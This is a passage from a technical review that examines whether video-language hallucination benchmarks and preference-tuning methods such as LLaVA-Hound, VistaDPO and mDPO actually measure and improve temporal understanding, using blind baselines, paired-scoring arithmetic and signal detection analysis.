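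By this analysis, only 125 of VideoHallucer's 1,000 planned pairs depend on when events happen relative to each other or to the clip. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score 87.5%, above the human score of 85%. The usual overall score averages the five categories, so even a large improvement on temporal questions has little effect on it. Doubling a model's accuracy on the 75 "which came first" pairs from 30% to 60% would raise the total by just over 2 points.

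Direct measurements would be better than this kind of analysis, but few exist. The EventHallusion paper doesn't report how models score without the video, with one frame or with shuffled frames. The main results in *VidHalluc* don't include any of these tests either, and the VideoHallucer leaderboard lists only ordinary runs, with at least four frames per clip.

One table in *EventHallusion* looks like a single-frame baseline but isn't one. Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called temporal contrastive decoding. Before each word, the software computes the model's scores for possible next words twice, once from the full set of frames and once from a smaller set. It then combines them as

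corrected score = (1 + α) × score with all frames − α × score with few frames

where α sets the strength of the correction. The idea is to subtract whatever the model would say when it has little information about time. With 8 frames in the smaller set, the correction raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 64.8% to 67.5%, or 11 questions out of 409. With a single frame in the smaller set, accuracy was 64.3%. In that test, the model still had all 32 frames as its main input, so the figure doesn't show how well it does with one frame.

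Gong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from another benchmark, CG-Bench, whose long videos have the relevant moments marked. They used 2,522 questions, including 444 from its hallucination category. When three video systems had the right part of a video, removing up to three quarters of its frames reduced accuracy only slightly. Most of these questions apparently need a few frames from the right place more than a dense sequence. However, Gong and colleagues didn't shuffle the frames, so the order of the remaining frames could still matter.

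### The case for surprising and static questions

In EventHallusion, Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out questions about chronological order. They argue that asking a model to order events that the question already names doesn't test whether it understands those events. They also object to reversed clips, because many events make no sense backwards. Instead, they chose cases where the usual answer is wrong. For example, if a video shows a person and a bicycle but no riding, a model that sees both and assumes the person is riding will fail. So will a model that uses only the text and guesses riding because people often ride bicycles.

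This is a sound test of reliance on a language prior. The prior raises scores on ordinary benchmarks but should lower them on EventHallusion, where a model has to override it with evidence from the video. A single frame may provide that evidence, since one clear view of the person kneeling by the wheel is enough. A high score then shows that the model used visual evidence, provided that it doesn't just say no by default.

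Zhang and colleagues also compared how well models recognise objects and events in the same clips. Two video models identified the objects about as well as people did but fell far behind on the events, so their main difficulty was not in seeing what was there. The comparison doesn't show that the models needed more frames, because understanding what someone is doing with an object can be hard even in a photograph.

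Without static questions, a benchmark would also miss many of the errors that users care about. If a model reports a knife in a security video that shows only a phone, the mistake is serious whether or not it involves time, and a training method that removes such errors is useful. VideoHallucer gives temporal questions their own category alongside objects, details and facts, and does not present the whole benchmark as a test of temporal understanding.

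Reporting one overall score is a problem when a developer describes an improvement in it as better temporal understanding. Separate scores for each category would help, although the temporal category includes questions about both order and duration. For VidHalluc's order questions, developers would also need to count answers that name both actions in the wrong order separately from answers that name only one action.

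### Attention on an anchor frame

Questions that need several frames are only useful if a model draws on several frames. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, found that some models concentrate their attention on one position in the video, whatever the video shows. Attention weights control how much each token draws on each of the others. To find the dominant frame, Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged the raw attention scores from the text tokens that follow the video, converted them into weights and added up the weights for each frame's tokens. The anchor frame is

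$$\kappa = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}} a_i^{(l)}$$

where a_i^(l) is the total weight on frame *i* in layer *l* of the language model, and 𝓛 is the set of layers they examined.

On VideoHallucer's object-relation and temporal questions, each model's anchor frame was usually in the same position. This was frame 1 for Video-LLaVA and frame 7 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. When Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the anchor frame with a black image, the attention mostly stayed on that position, so the anchor was not selected for being the most informative frame. In one example, Video-LLaVA's attention was concentrated on an early frame showing an old radio, and the model missed someone pouring coffee later.

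The black-frame test also shows that attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. A black image contains no information about the clip, so the answer can't come from it even if the model gives it a large weight. To test the effect on answers, Liu, Liu and colleagues let LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B encode every frame normally and then blocked attention to one frame in most layers of the language model. Paired accuracy on VideoHallucer was 27.1% without blocking. It rose to 29.3% when they blocked the anchor frame, and fell to 26.6% when they blocked a random frame and to 25.3% when they blocked frame 4.

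The improvement of 2.2 points is about 21 pairs. If a tenth of the pairs changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive. The small changes from blocking other frames could well be noise. They would also make sense if most VideoHallucer questions don't depend on any particular frame, since neighbouring frames often show the same thing.

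Liu, Liu and colleagues built a correction that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It increases attention to all frames in the middle and later layers, with the largest increase for the frames that receive the least. They report that it reduces hallucinations in several model families. The correction may help a model notice an object or action it would have overlooked, which could improve its answers to both static and temporal questions.

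An anchor frame is a feature of how a model distributes its attention, so finding one doesn't show that a question can be answered from a single frame. A model may spread its attention evenly and still answer from one static cue, and a model with a strong anchor may fail on a question that could be answered from any other frame. The blocking test kept the remaining frames in their original order, so it can't show whether the extra correct answers came from better use of sequence or from using more of the clip.

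## Vidpair-Halluc and TimeBlind: paired videos that remove static cues

The two clips in a VidHalluc pair look different, so one frame is often enough to tell them apart. Two benchmarks from 2026 pair clips that look alike. Vidpair-Halluc keeps the background fixed and changes what the question is about. TimeBlind is designed to match everything a still image can show, so that the clips differ only in what happens over time.

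### Clips generated in pairs

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, point out that two real clips usually differ in setting, camera movement and action all at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused a model's error. Matched footage is expensive to produce by hand, so they generate it in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a three-sentence story with a blank in it and three values that could fill the blank. In one story, a woman gets ready to "choose" or "fold" a dress.
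2. An image generator draws a starting picture, and an image editor changes only the part that depends on the blank.
3. A video generator makes a five-second clip for each sentence. Every clip after the first begins from the last frame of the previous one, so that people and places stay the same.
4. Software joins the three clips into a 15-second video and pairs it with a contrasting one.

The contrasting video may show a different story in the same setting, differ in one altered or masked clip, or be the same video played backwards. Human reviewers removed pairs in which the background drifted or the intended difference was unclear. This left 1,000 pairs, with 4,000 yes-or-no, 4,000 multiple-choice and 3,523 open-ended questions. About two thirds of the benchmark is spatial and one third temporal.

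In this benchmark, "background" means whatever the question doesn't ask about. This is usually the setting, but when the question is about the setting, the person in it counts as background and stays fixed. Where the setting stays the same, paired clips have an average DINOv2 similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. Huang and colleagues computed this from only the opening frame of each clip, so the control for later frames depends on the reviewers.

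Using the same background in both clips removes scene cues, but the changed object or action is still a static cue if a single frame shows it. One sample question asks what a child was getting ready to do with a balloon, with the options inflate, pop, paint or tie. If both clips in a pair show the same child in the same garden, the garden can't reveal the answer, but a single frame of a paintbrush touching the balloon still could.

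Some of the stories require more than one frame. In one, a runner speeds up, slows down or keeps a steady pace. In another, a child walks, runs and jumps in an order that varies between versions. The reversed pairs are the strictest test, because both videos contain the same frames.

### What the Vidpair-Halluc scores combine

For the yes-or-no questions, Huang and colleagues compute a paired accuracy, in which the model must answer a question correctly for both videos. They also compute vAcc, which counts a video as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. The published yes-or-no score is an average of the two, weighted by the number of items behind each. For multiple choice, they report vAcc and an F1 score, which combines how often a model's choices are right with how many of the right answers it finds. They don't report plain accuracy on single questions, so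 the F1 score is the nearest substitute.

| | Multiple choice, F1 | Multiple choice, whole video correct | Yes-or-no, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 58.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.5 | 42.9 | 41.7 |
| People | 89.2 | 79.7 | 74.3 |

GPT-5.4 scores 19 points lower in the second column than in the first, and people score almost 10 points lower. Matched backgrounds don't cause this drop, because vAcc groups the questions about one video and never involves its partner. Independent errors would produce a drop of about this size. The 4,000 multiple-choice questions cover 2,000 videos, an average of two per video. If people answer 89.2% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will get both right 0.892², or 79.6%, of the time, almost exactly the reported figure. The same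 calculation gives 64.8% for GPT-5.4, slightly above its actual score. These checks are rough because F1 only approximates accuracy.

Only the yes-or-no score tests whether a model can tell paired videos apart, and a model can earn some credit on it by always giving the same answer. LLaMA-VID, an older open model, answered yes about 50 percentage points too often, so it must have answered yes nearly every time, yet it scored 18.8%. It would have scored far lower if every question had opposite answers for the two videos and every video had one question whose answer was yes and one whose answer was no. Some of the linked questions must therefore share the same correct answer.

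Huang and colleagues found that most models do worse on Vidpair-Halluc than on VidHalluc, and they attribute this to the fixed backgrounds. But the two benchmarks also differ in their questions, scoring and clip sources, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the background. Generating the same stories with and without a matched background would test this effect directly.

### Two videos crossed with two questions

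Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, built 600 test instances, each with two videos and two questions. In one instance, a girl walks in a park and gradually speeds up in the first video and slows down in the second. The correct answers are:

| | Does the girl gradually speed up? | Does the girl gradually slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| First video | yes | no |
| Second video | no | yes |

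The model receives one video and one question at a time, which makes four trials per instance and 2,400 in all. In every instance, each question must have different answers for the two videos, and each video must have different answers to the two questions. A model that ignores the video but answers each question consistently will therefore get exactly two of the four trials right, as will a model that ignores the question and always answers yes.

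The main score, instance accuracy, counts an instance as correct only if all four answers are right. A model that guesses independently on each trial has a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} = 6.25\%$$

of doing this. As with other linked questions, a model that guesses consistently does better. If it picks speeding up or slowing down at random for each video and answers both questions accordingly, it will get all four right in a quarter of the instances. An instance accuracy of 25% is therefore weaker evidence than its distance from 6.25% suggests. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 25.8%, though it also got 66.9% of the single trials right, which is well above the 50% that either kind of guessing would give.

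The instances fall into three groups of about 200. The first covers events, such as opening or closing a door. The second covers how an event unfolds, including its speed, force, direction and duration. The third covers relations between events, such as whether one overlaps or causes another. Most videos last less than 15 seconds, and the average is 8.5 seconds.

### GPT-5 with reduced input

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the usual reduced inputs, sampling one frame per second. The table gives percentages.

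| Input | Single trials | Same question, both videos | Same video, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| No video | 47.3 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| One random frame | 52.2 | 14.8 | 32.3 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6 | 10.7 | 23.2 | 3.0 |
| Ordered frames | 77.3 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 46.3 |
| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.2 |

All three reduced inputs give an instance accuracy below that of independent guessing because GPT-5 doesn't guess independently. As with VidHalluc's paired clips, a model without the video can get both right only if its answer happens to vary between runs.

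The single trials are easier to interpret. On these, GPT-5 has a multi-frame gain of 25 points and an order gain of 28, and it scores no more than about two points above chance with any reduced input. This is much stronger evidence of dependence on several ordered frames than any of the 2024 hallucination benchmarks provides.

The shortcuts that Li, Zhao and colleagues tested leave GPT-5 at chance, so they can't explain its 77.3% accuracy on single trials with the ordered video. This undermines their suggestion that high single-trial scores often come from shortcuts, which they base on the much lower instance accuracy. Most of the drop to 46.3% instance accuracy comes from requiring four correct answers. If GPT-5's errors were independent across trials, its instance accuracy would be 0.773⁴, or about 36%. It did better because its errors cluster in some instances and leave others entirely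 correct.

Every model in the paper also answered the same question correctly for both videos less often than it answered both questions correctly for the same video. Li, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models hallucinate from patterns in the text more than they misread the video. But a purely visual failure would produce the same result. A model that thinks the girl speeds up in both videos will answer both questions correctly for the first video and both incorrectly for the second. It will score 50% when graded by video and 0% when graded by question, whatever caused the mistake.

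The shuffled result probably overstates how much the questions depend on order. Some instances ask whether a person holds a cup briefly or for a long time, or holds it for longer than a book, neither of which requires frame order. The reported percentages imply that, with the frames in order, GPT-5 solved 12 of the 28 instances on duration and 20 of the 44 that compare events. With shuffled frames, it solved only 18 of all 600 instances. Part of the loss may come from the strangeness of the input, a problem that also affects the shuffled-frame tests on TempCompass.

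Part of the gap between models and people comes from the sampling rate. At five frames per second, instance accuracy rose to 51.0% for GPT-5 and from 48.2% to 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, still far below the human score of 98.2%. Both of these 2025 models scored lower at ten frames per second, so missing frames can't explain the whole gap.

### One frame on both benchmarks

Song and colleagues included both benchmarks in their audit of shortcuts, so the two can be roughly compared. The results below cover only the multiple-choice questions in each 300-question sample. The percentages are consistent with about 104 such questions for Vidpair-Halluc and 181 for TimeBlind. The audit gives two results for 32 ordered frames.

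| Input | Vidpair-Halluc | TimeBlind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| No video | 29.8% | 47.5% |
| One frame | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| 32 ordered frames | 42.7% and 46.2% | 70.9% and 82.3% |

On Vidpair-Halluc, accuracy is 8 points above chance with one frame and 9 to 13 points above chance with 32 frames. On TimeBlind, accuracy is at chance with one frame and more than 20 points above chance with 32. One would expect this difference if Vidpair-Halluc's fixed background leaves the changed object visible in a single frame and TimeBlind's stricter matching does not.

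The evidence for TimeBlind is fairly good because it agrees with the separate tests of GPT-5. The evidence for Vidpair-Halluc is much weaker. The difference between 41.3% and 46.2% is five questions, about the size of the sampling error in either score. Song and colleagues also used more than one model in the audit, so small differences between rows may reflect differences between the models.

A larger problem is that the audit's Vidpair-Halluc scores are surprisingly low. Huang and colleagues report F1 scores of about 80 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the audit's models, which are at least as recent, get less than half of the questions right. The answer format may be responsible. Song and colleagues treat a blind score at least 10 points below chance as a warning of a format problem, and one of their blind scores for Vidpair-Halluc is 14 points below chance. If the scoring program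 rejects many answers, it could hide a real benefit from seeing more frames.

One comparison in the audit tests the same model on the same questions with and without the video. Of 96 Vidpair-Halluc questions, the model answered 24 correctly only with the video and 6 correctly only without it. Of 110 TimeBlind questions, the counts were 36 and 16. The video clearly helps on both benchmarks, but whether the help comes from one frame or from many is well established only for TimeBlind.

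All these figures are for single questions. A random sample of 300 of TimeBlind's 2,400 trials will rarely include all four trials from the same instance, so it can't provide an instance accuracy to compare with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### What close matching costs

Using generated clips makes it easier to match the videos in a pair, but it also introduces errors. Reviewers accepted about 63% of first-attempt clips from an earlier version of the video generator and about 83% from a later one. They removed the rejected clips, but people still scored only 74.3% on Vidpair-Halluc's yes-or-no questions. On TimeBlind, where most of the videos are real, people scored 98.2% under a stricter rule. Some of the Vidpair-Halluc questions are therefore probably ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, and a model's mistakes on those questions aren't hallucinations.

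TimeBlind avoids much of this by using staged footage. Ten participants recorded 57.7% of the videos, following scripts that kept the people, props and camera angle the same. Another 24.0% come from the internet and 18.3% from simulation software. GPT-5's accuracy varied with the source. It solved 49.3% of the internet instances and 39.1% of the simulated ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 47% to 49% on all three kinds.

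Close matching also limits which events a benchmark can test. Each event needs two versions that look the same in a still image and that a few people can act out in several seconds. Opening and closing a door works, but a misunderstanding that develops over an hour-long meeting does not. GPT-5 wrote most of the scripts, which might have narrowed the range further or favoured GPT-5. To check, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested models on 50 extra instances scripted by people. GPT-5 scored 48.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 52.0%, close to their results on the main set, so there is no sign that the scripts favoured GPT-5.

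Some event types have very few instances. On force, such as opening a door gently or forcefully, GPT-5 solved 3 of 18 instances (16.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro solved 9 (50.0%). The paper's warning that models are weak on physical qualities is better supported by the combined results for all six types in that group, where GPT-5 solved 32.4% of 204 instances.

Requiring four correct answers also penalises random errors heavily. A model that understands every event but makes independent random errors on 10% of trials would have an instance accuracy of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Halving the error rate to 5% would raise instance accuracy to about 81%, even though the model would understand time no better. Training could produce this gain merely by making answers more consistent, so comparisons before and after training should also report accuracy on single trials, preferably with the reduced inputs.

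Finally, paired items provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated items. TimeBlind's 2,400 trials come from 600 instances, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's instance accuracy runs from 44% to 52%. Its 1.9-point lead over GPT-5 is well within sampling error.

Song and colleagues' attackers that used other questions did no better than chance on either benchmark. But anyone who knows TimeBlind's two rules can work out all four answers in a yes-or-no instance from any one of them. If some of the trials entered a model's training data, holding out the others would not be enough to make them a fair test.

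## Preference tuning on ordinary video answers: LLaVA-Hound and later methods

By the time TimeBlind came out in 2026, developers had been tuning video models to reduce hallucination for about two years and judging the results on older benchmarks. Many of their methods train on pairs of ordinary answers, one better and one worse, to the same question about the same unaltered clip. The model learns from the differences between the two answers, and the order of events is only one of many things they can differ on.

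### Answers ranked from a caption

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, describe their model, LLaVA-Hound, as the first successful use of DPO on video. It has the same design as Video-LLaVA, an open model from 2023. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, so they used a language model that reads a caption in place of the video. They built the training data in five steps:

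1. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote a detailed caption for each of 900,000 videos from ten evenly spaced frames.
2. ChatGPT wrote three questions with answers for each of 80,000 captions. LLaVA-Hound learned to reproduce first the captions and then these answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.
3. For 20,000 of the questions, LLaVA-Hound received the video and generated six answers, with enough randomness to make them differ.
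4. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5. It had the question, the reference answer and the caption, but no frames.
5. For each question, a random answer with a score of at least 3 became the preferred response, and a random answer with a lower score became the rejected one. Questions without answers on both sides dropped out, which left about 17,000 pairs.

The scoring cost less than $20. To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V rate 490 pairs of answers using the video frames themselves. Excluding ties, the two sets of scores agreed on the better answer a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

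The caption also limits which errors the judge can catch. If the caption for the kitchen clip says only that a man checks two pots, ChatGPT can reject an answer that mentions a dog, but it can't tell whether an answer has the lids in the right order. Some captions describe sequences, because GPT-4V was instructed to include changes over time, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the order of events determines the preferred answer.

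On three sets of open-ended questions, DPO raised LLaVA-Hound's average accuracy from 62.7% to 70.8%. The largest gain, more than 11 points, was on MSRVTT-QA, where a model that Lei and colleagues trained on single frames had come within a point of the best multi-frame models. Changing the grader made a bigger difference than DPO did. Before DPO, the model averaged 62.7% with one version of ChatGPT as grader and 74.8% with an earlier version.

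Zhang and colleagues also wrote new questions for seven video collections. On Something-Something v2, the collection of fine-grained actions, DPO raised accuracy from 35.1% to 48.9%. This is the paper's best evidence of improvement on events, but the test closely resembles the training. The same version of ChatGPT that had built the preference pairs used captions to grade the answers, and a score of 3 counted as correct. The model may have learned to give answers that just reach that score. On the questions about MSVD, another of the collections, the share of correct answers rose by 6.7 percentage points, while the average score rose only from 3.09 to 3.12. Moving that many answers from 2 to 3 would by itself raise the average by about 0.07, so other scores must have fallen.

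### The levels of VistaDPO

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VistaDPO*, argue that comparing whole responses is too coarse for video. They drew on 14 existing datasets to build 7,200 questions with preferred and rejected answers, and annotators marked the relevant times, frames and regions. About 44% of the questions concern actions, changing relations or sequences. The training then adds up losses at several levels:

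- At the response level, the model compares the preferred answer with two rejected ones. One fits the clip but contains an error, such as a wrong action or order, and the other has nothing to do with the clip.
- At the video level, it compares the right clip with an unrelated one.
- At the clip level, it compares the segment that shows the event with a segment that doesn't.
- At the object level, it compares a key frame with a copy in which a mask covers the important region. A further term works on the individual words of the answer.

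The table gives their results in percentages. "Hound-DPO" is their name for tuning in the style of LLaVA-Hound, and PLLaVA is another open model.

| Model | VideoHallucer, basic | VideoHallucer, hallucinated | VideoHallucer, both in a pair | EventHallusion, yes-or-no | EventHallusion, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |
| with Hound-DPO | 83.4 | 43.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 9.5 |
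| with VistaDPO | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 67.2 | 12.1 |
| PLLaVA | 75.1 | 55.5 | 38.1 | 60.6 | 6.1 |
| with Hound-DPO | 69.3 | 58.1 | 36.2 | 45.7 | 9.8 |
| with VistaDPO | 82.5 | 72.1 | 57.8 | 68.9 | 12.7 |

The comparison between Video-LLaVA and Hound-DPO probably measures more than the effect of preference tuning. On three other question sets, the Hound-DPO row repeats the scores that Zhang and colleagues published for LLaVA-Hound, so Hound-DPO is most likely the finished LLaVA-Hound model, which was also trained on 900,000 captions.

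VistaDPO raised Video-LLaVA's paired accuracy by 36.5 points, to slightly above GPT-4o's 53.3% on the VideoHallucer leaderboard. Better use of the order of events can't account for most of this gain, because only 125 of the 1,000 planned pairs depend on when events happen. Going from none of those right to all of them would add only 12.5 points. The improvement also carried over poorly to free descriptions of unusual events, where the tuned model described only 12.1% of the events correctly, up from 7.6%.

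The training data contributed more to the improvement than the levels did. Ordinary DPO on the new questions raised Video-LLaVA from 17.8% to 38.1%, over half of the total gain. Adding the second kind of rejected answer raised it to 39.8%, the video level to 46.6%, the clip level to 49.4%, and the word and object levels to 54.3%. Removing only the clip-level loss from the full method lowered the score by 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues present this loss as the temporal part of the method, although one frame is often enough to tell a segment that shows an event from one that doesn't.

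The VistaDPO paper's best evidence about order comes from playing the clips in VideoHallucer's temporal category backwards and changing the answer key to match. Video-LLaVA and Hound-DPO lost a lot of accuracy, and VistaDPO lost little. A model that guesses the usual order of events should do badly on reversed clips, so the result counts in VistaDPO's favour. However, the other two models also lost accuracy on questions about which event lasts longer, and reversing a clip doesn't change those answers. Some of the loss must therefore have another cause, such as unfamiliar input, and VistaDPO may just handle such input better.

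Huang and colleagues also tried reversed clips as the rejected videos in training. They report 67.2% with reversed clips and 54.3% with unrelated clips. These are also the main model's scores on EventHallusion and VideoHallucer, so the large gap may come from comparing results on two different benchmarks.

### How the loss can fall without better use of time

Suppose the preferred answer about the kitchen clip is "He lifts the blue lid, then the red one." If the rejected answer adds a long passage about the man's feelings, the model can tell the two apart by length. If it says that he lifts the lids to feed a horse, the wording alone makes it implausible. If it replaces the red lid with a green one, a single frame of the stove is enough to rule it out. The model needs the order of the frames only when the rejected answer is something like "He lifts the red lid, then the blue one," and even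 then it could learn a usual order from the text if the training data had one.

The DPO loss falls whichever of these differences the model uses, so wording alone can go a long way. Suppose tuning changes the probability of a response only according to its wording:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid V,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid V,q)} = \frac{e^{f(r,q)}}{Z(V,q)}$$

Here f is any score based on the response and the question, such as a bonus for brevity. The constant Z cancels, as in the derivation of DPO, and the loss for a pair becomes

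$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[f(r^+,q)-f(r^-,q)]\big)$$

The video no longer appears. If the preferred response is the shorter one in 80% of the pairs, a fixed bonus for the shorter response can bring the average loss down from 0.69 to

$$-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2 \approx 0.50$$

The model then ranks 80% of the training pairs correctly without having learned anything about video.

Learning an easy cue also weakens the training signal for a harder one. Each pair affects the model's weights in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct ranking. This factor starts at 0.5 for every pair. Once the model has learned the bonus for brevity, the factor falls to 0.2 for pairs whose shorter answer is preferred, even if the two answers also differ in the order of events.

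In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of this problem with still images. They tuned Bunny, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions did about equally well on MMHalBench, an image hallucination benchmark, so most of what ordinary DPO taught this model must have been available from the text. The experiment covered only one small model and one benchmark, but *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) still lists reliance on text over images among the central challenges of preference tuning.

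The loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the earlier example with β at 0.3, doubling the probability of r⁺ and halving that of r⁻ lowered the loss to about 0.51. Cutting the probability of r⁺ to half its original value and that of r⁻ to an eighth gives the same loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of these two changes. The lost probability goes to other, unranked answers, which may contain new errors. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LeanPO* that the probabilities of both responses fall during DPO on video pairs, and more steeply than in a text-only comparison model.

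LeanPO replaces DPO's reward with the average log-probability per token and trains on new preference pairs. The model writes the preferred answers when given the reference answer as a hint and an instruction to enrich the response. It writes the rejected answers from a distorted video without the hint. The preferred answers are therefore likely to be more accurate, but also fuller, and a model can learn to write fuller answers without using the frames.

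LeanPO raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's score on Video-MME from 38.8% to 43.6%, and ordinary DPO on the same pairs raised it to 42.4%. Wang, Huang and colleagues did not test LeanPO on a hallucination benchmark. They describe Video-MME as focused on temporal reasoning, but VBenchComp classified only 13.7% of Video-MME's questions as Temporal.

Preference pairs that are too easy to tell apart may teach a model nothing useful. When Wang, Huang and colleagues used LLaVA-Hound's reference answers as the preferred responses, DPO left the Video-MME score at 38.7%. In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues used reference answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected, and accuracy fell by 3 points. A likely reason is that reference answers differ in style from the model's own, so the model could tell them apart by style alone.

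### Pairs that require the video

The remedy in *mDPO* is to add pairs in which only the image differs. The question and the answer stay the same, and the model has to give the answer a higher probability with the original image than with a random crop of it. In the notation used for video, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+\mid V^+,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^+\mid V^+,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+\mid V^-,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^+\mid V^-,q)}\right)$$

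where V⁺ is the right visual input and V⁻ the wrong one. Any bonus for wording now applies equally to both terms and no longer helps. Together with a further term that keeps the preferred answer from becoming less likely, this lowered Bunny's hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 56% with ordinary DPO to 42%. Later methods for images also keep the answer fixed, according to *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

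VistaDPO's video-level loss has the same aim, but the second term in the printed formula contains the rejected answer as well as the rejected video. Unless this is a misprint, the two terms contain different answers, and the model can again lower the loss from text alone.

When a preference pair keeps the answer fixed and changes the video, the model must use the video but can ignore time, since one frame is enough to distinguish a kitchen from an unrelated clip. To make the model use frame order, a pair needs two videos with the same frames in different orders. The table shows which kinds of evidence can lower the loss for each type of pair.

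| What the training compares | Text alone | One random frame | All frames, unordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sampled answers to one clip | yes | yes | yes |
| One answer, with its clip and an unrelated clip | no | yes | yes |
| One answer, with a clip and its reversal | no | no | no |
| Two answers, each correct for one direction of a clip | no | no | no |

The third type still has a loophole. A model could learn to recognise that a clip is running backwards, perhaps from the way water falls or people walk, and lower the probability of every answer to it without knowing which event came first.

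The last type closes this loophole by pairing each of two clips with the same two answers, as TimeBlind does with questions. "Blue lid first" is the preferred answer for the forward clip, and "red lid first" for the reversed one. If a model lowers both answers' probabilities equally because a clip looks strange, the gap between them doesn't change. A preference based on wording helps with one clip and hurts equally with the other. The bonus that lowered the loss to 0.50 in the earlier example would give an average loss of 0.92 here, worse than the 0.69 of an untrained preference. The only remaining shortcut is to use a single frame from a known position, such as the first.

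### A stricter threshold for saying yes

Ordinary pairs can also make a model more cautious, and on yes-or-no questions caution can look like better perception. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each claim gives the model some amount of evidence, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the equal-variance version, the evidence for true claims and for false claims follows two normal curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the model can tell the claims apart:

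d′ = z(share of yes answers to true claims) − z(share of yes answers to false claims)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

In a hypothetical example, a model is tested on a benchmark with pairs like VideoHallucer's. Before tuning, it gets 90% of the factual questions right and 40% of the hallucinated ones, so it answers yes to 60% of the false claims. Its d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Tuning then raises the model's threshold for answering yes by 0.29 standard deviations and changes nothing else.

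| Invented model | Factual questions | Hallucinated questions | Both in a pair | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 40% | 36% | 1.03 |
| Stricter threshold | 84% | about 51% | about 43% | 1.03 |
| Best threshold | about 70% | about 70% | about 49% | 1.03 |

The paired figures assume that errors on the two questions are independent. Paired accuracy rises by 7 points with the stricter threshold and could rise by over 12, although the model is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

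The published scores for Hound-DPO fit this pattern closely. Accuracy on basic questions fell from 95.1% for Video-LLaVA to 83.4% for Hound-DPO, while accuracy on hallucinated questions rose from 20.3% to 43.0%. By the formula above, d′ hardly changed, from 0.82 to 0.79, but paired accuracy rose by 11.7 points. PLLaVA was already much more balanced and had little to gain from a new threshold, and its paired accuracy fell by about 2 points with Hound-DPO.

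In EventHallusion's Misleading group, where the correct answer is always no, Hound-DPO raised Video-LLaVA's score from 41.2% to 63.7%, but on the Mix clips, where the correct answer is sometimes yes, the score fell from 57.5% to 15.5%. A stronger tendency to answer no could explain both changes. The answer format may also have contributed, because the scoring program checks only the first word and LLaVA-Hound was trained on long answers.

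VistaDPO, by contrast, raised accuracy on both types of VideoHallucer question, and d′ rose from 0.82 to about 2.5 for Video-LLaVA and from 0.82 to 1.5 for PLLaVA. The tuned models became better at telling true claims from false ones, but d′ does not show whether they saw more in the clips or learned which claims tend to be false. A blind baseline before and after tuning would distinguish these explanations.

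### Hallucination gains beside temporal gains

If preference tuning reduced hallucination by improving how models use temporal information, scores should also rise on benchmarks that depend on frame order. *SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that allow this comparison for three trained methods. TPO, from Li, Wang and colleagues, uses rejected answers that come from irrelevant or missing frames. RRPO, also a preference-tuning method, applies its reward to parts of a response. ArrowRL, from Xue and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to make a model interpret forward and reversed clips differently. The table gives each method's change in percentage points from its own base model.

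| Method | Base model | VidHalluc | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion | TempCompass | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | LLaVA-Video-7B | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| RRPO | LLaVA-Video-7B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +4.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| ArrowRL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.3 | +1.4 | +5.6 | −0.3 | +2.7 |

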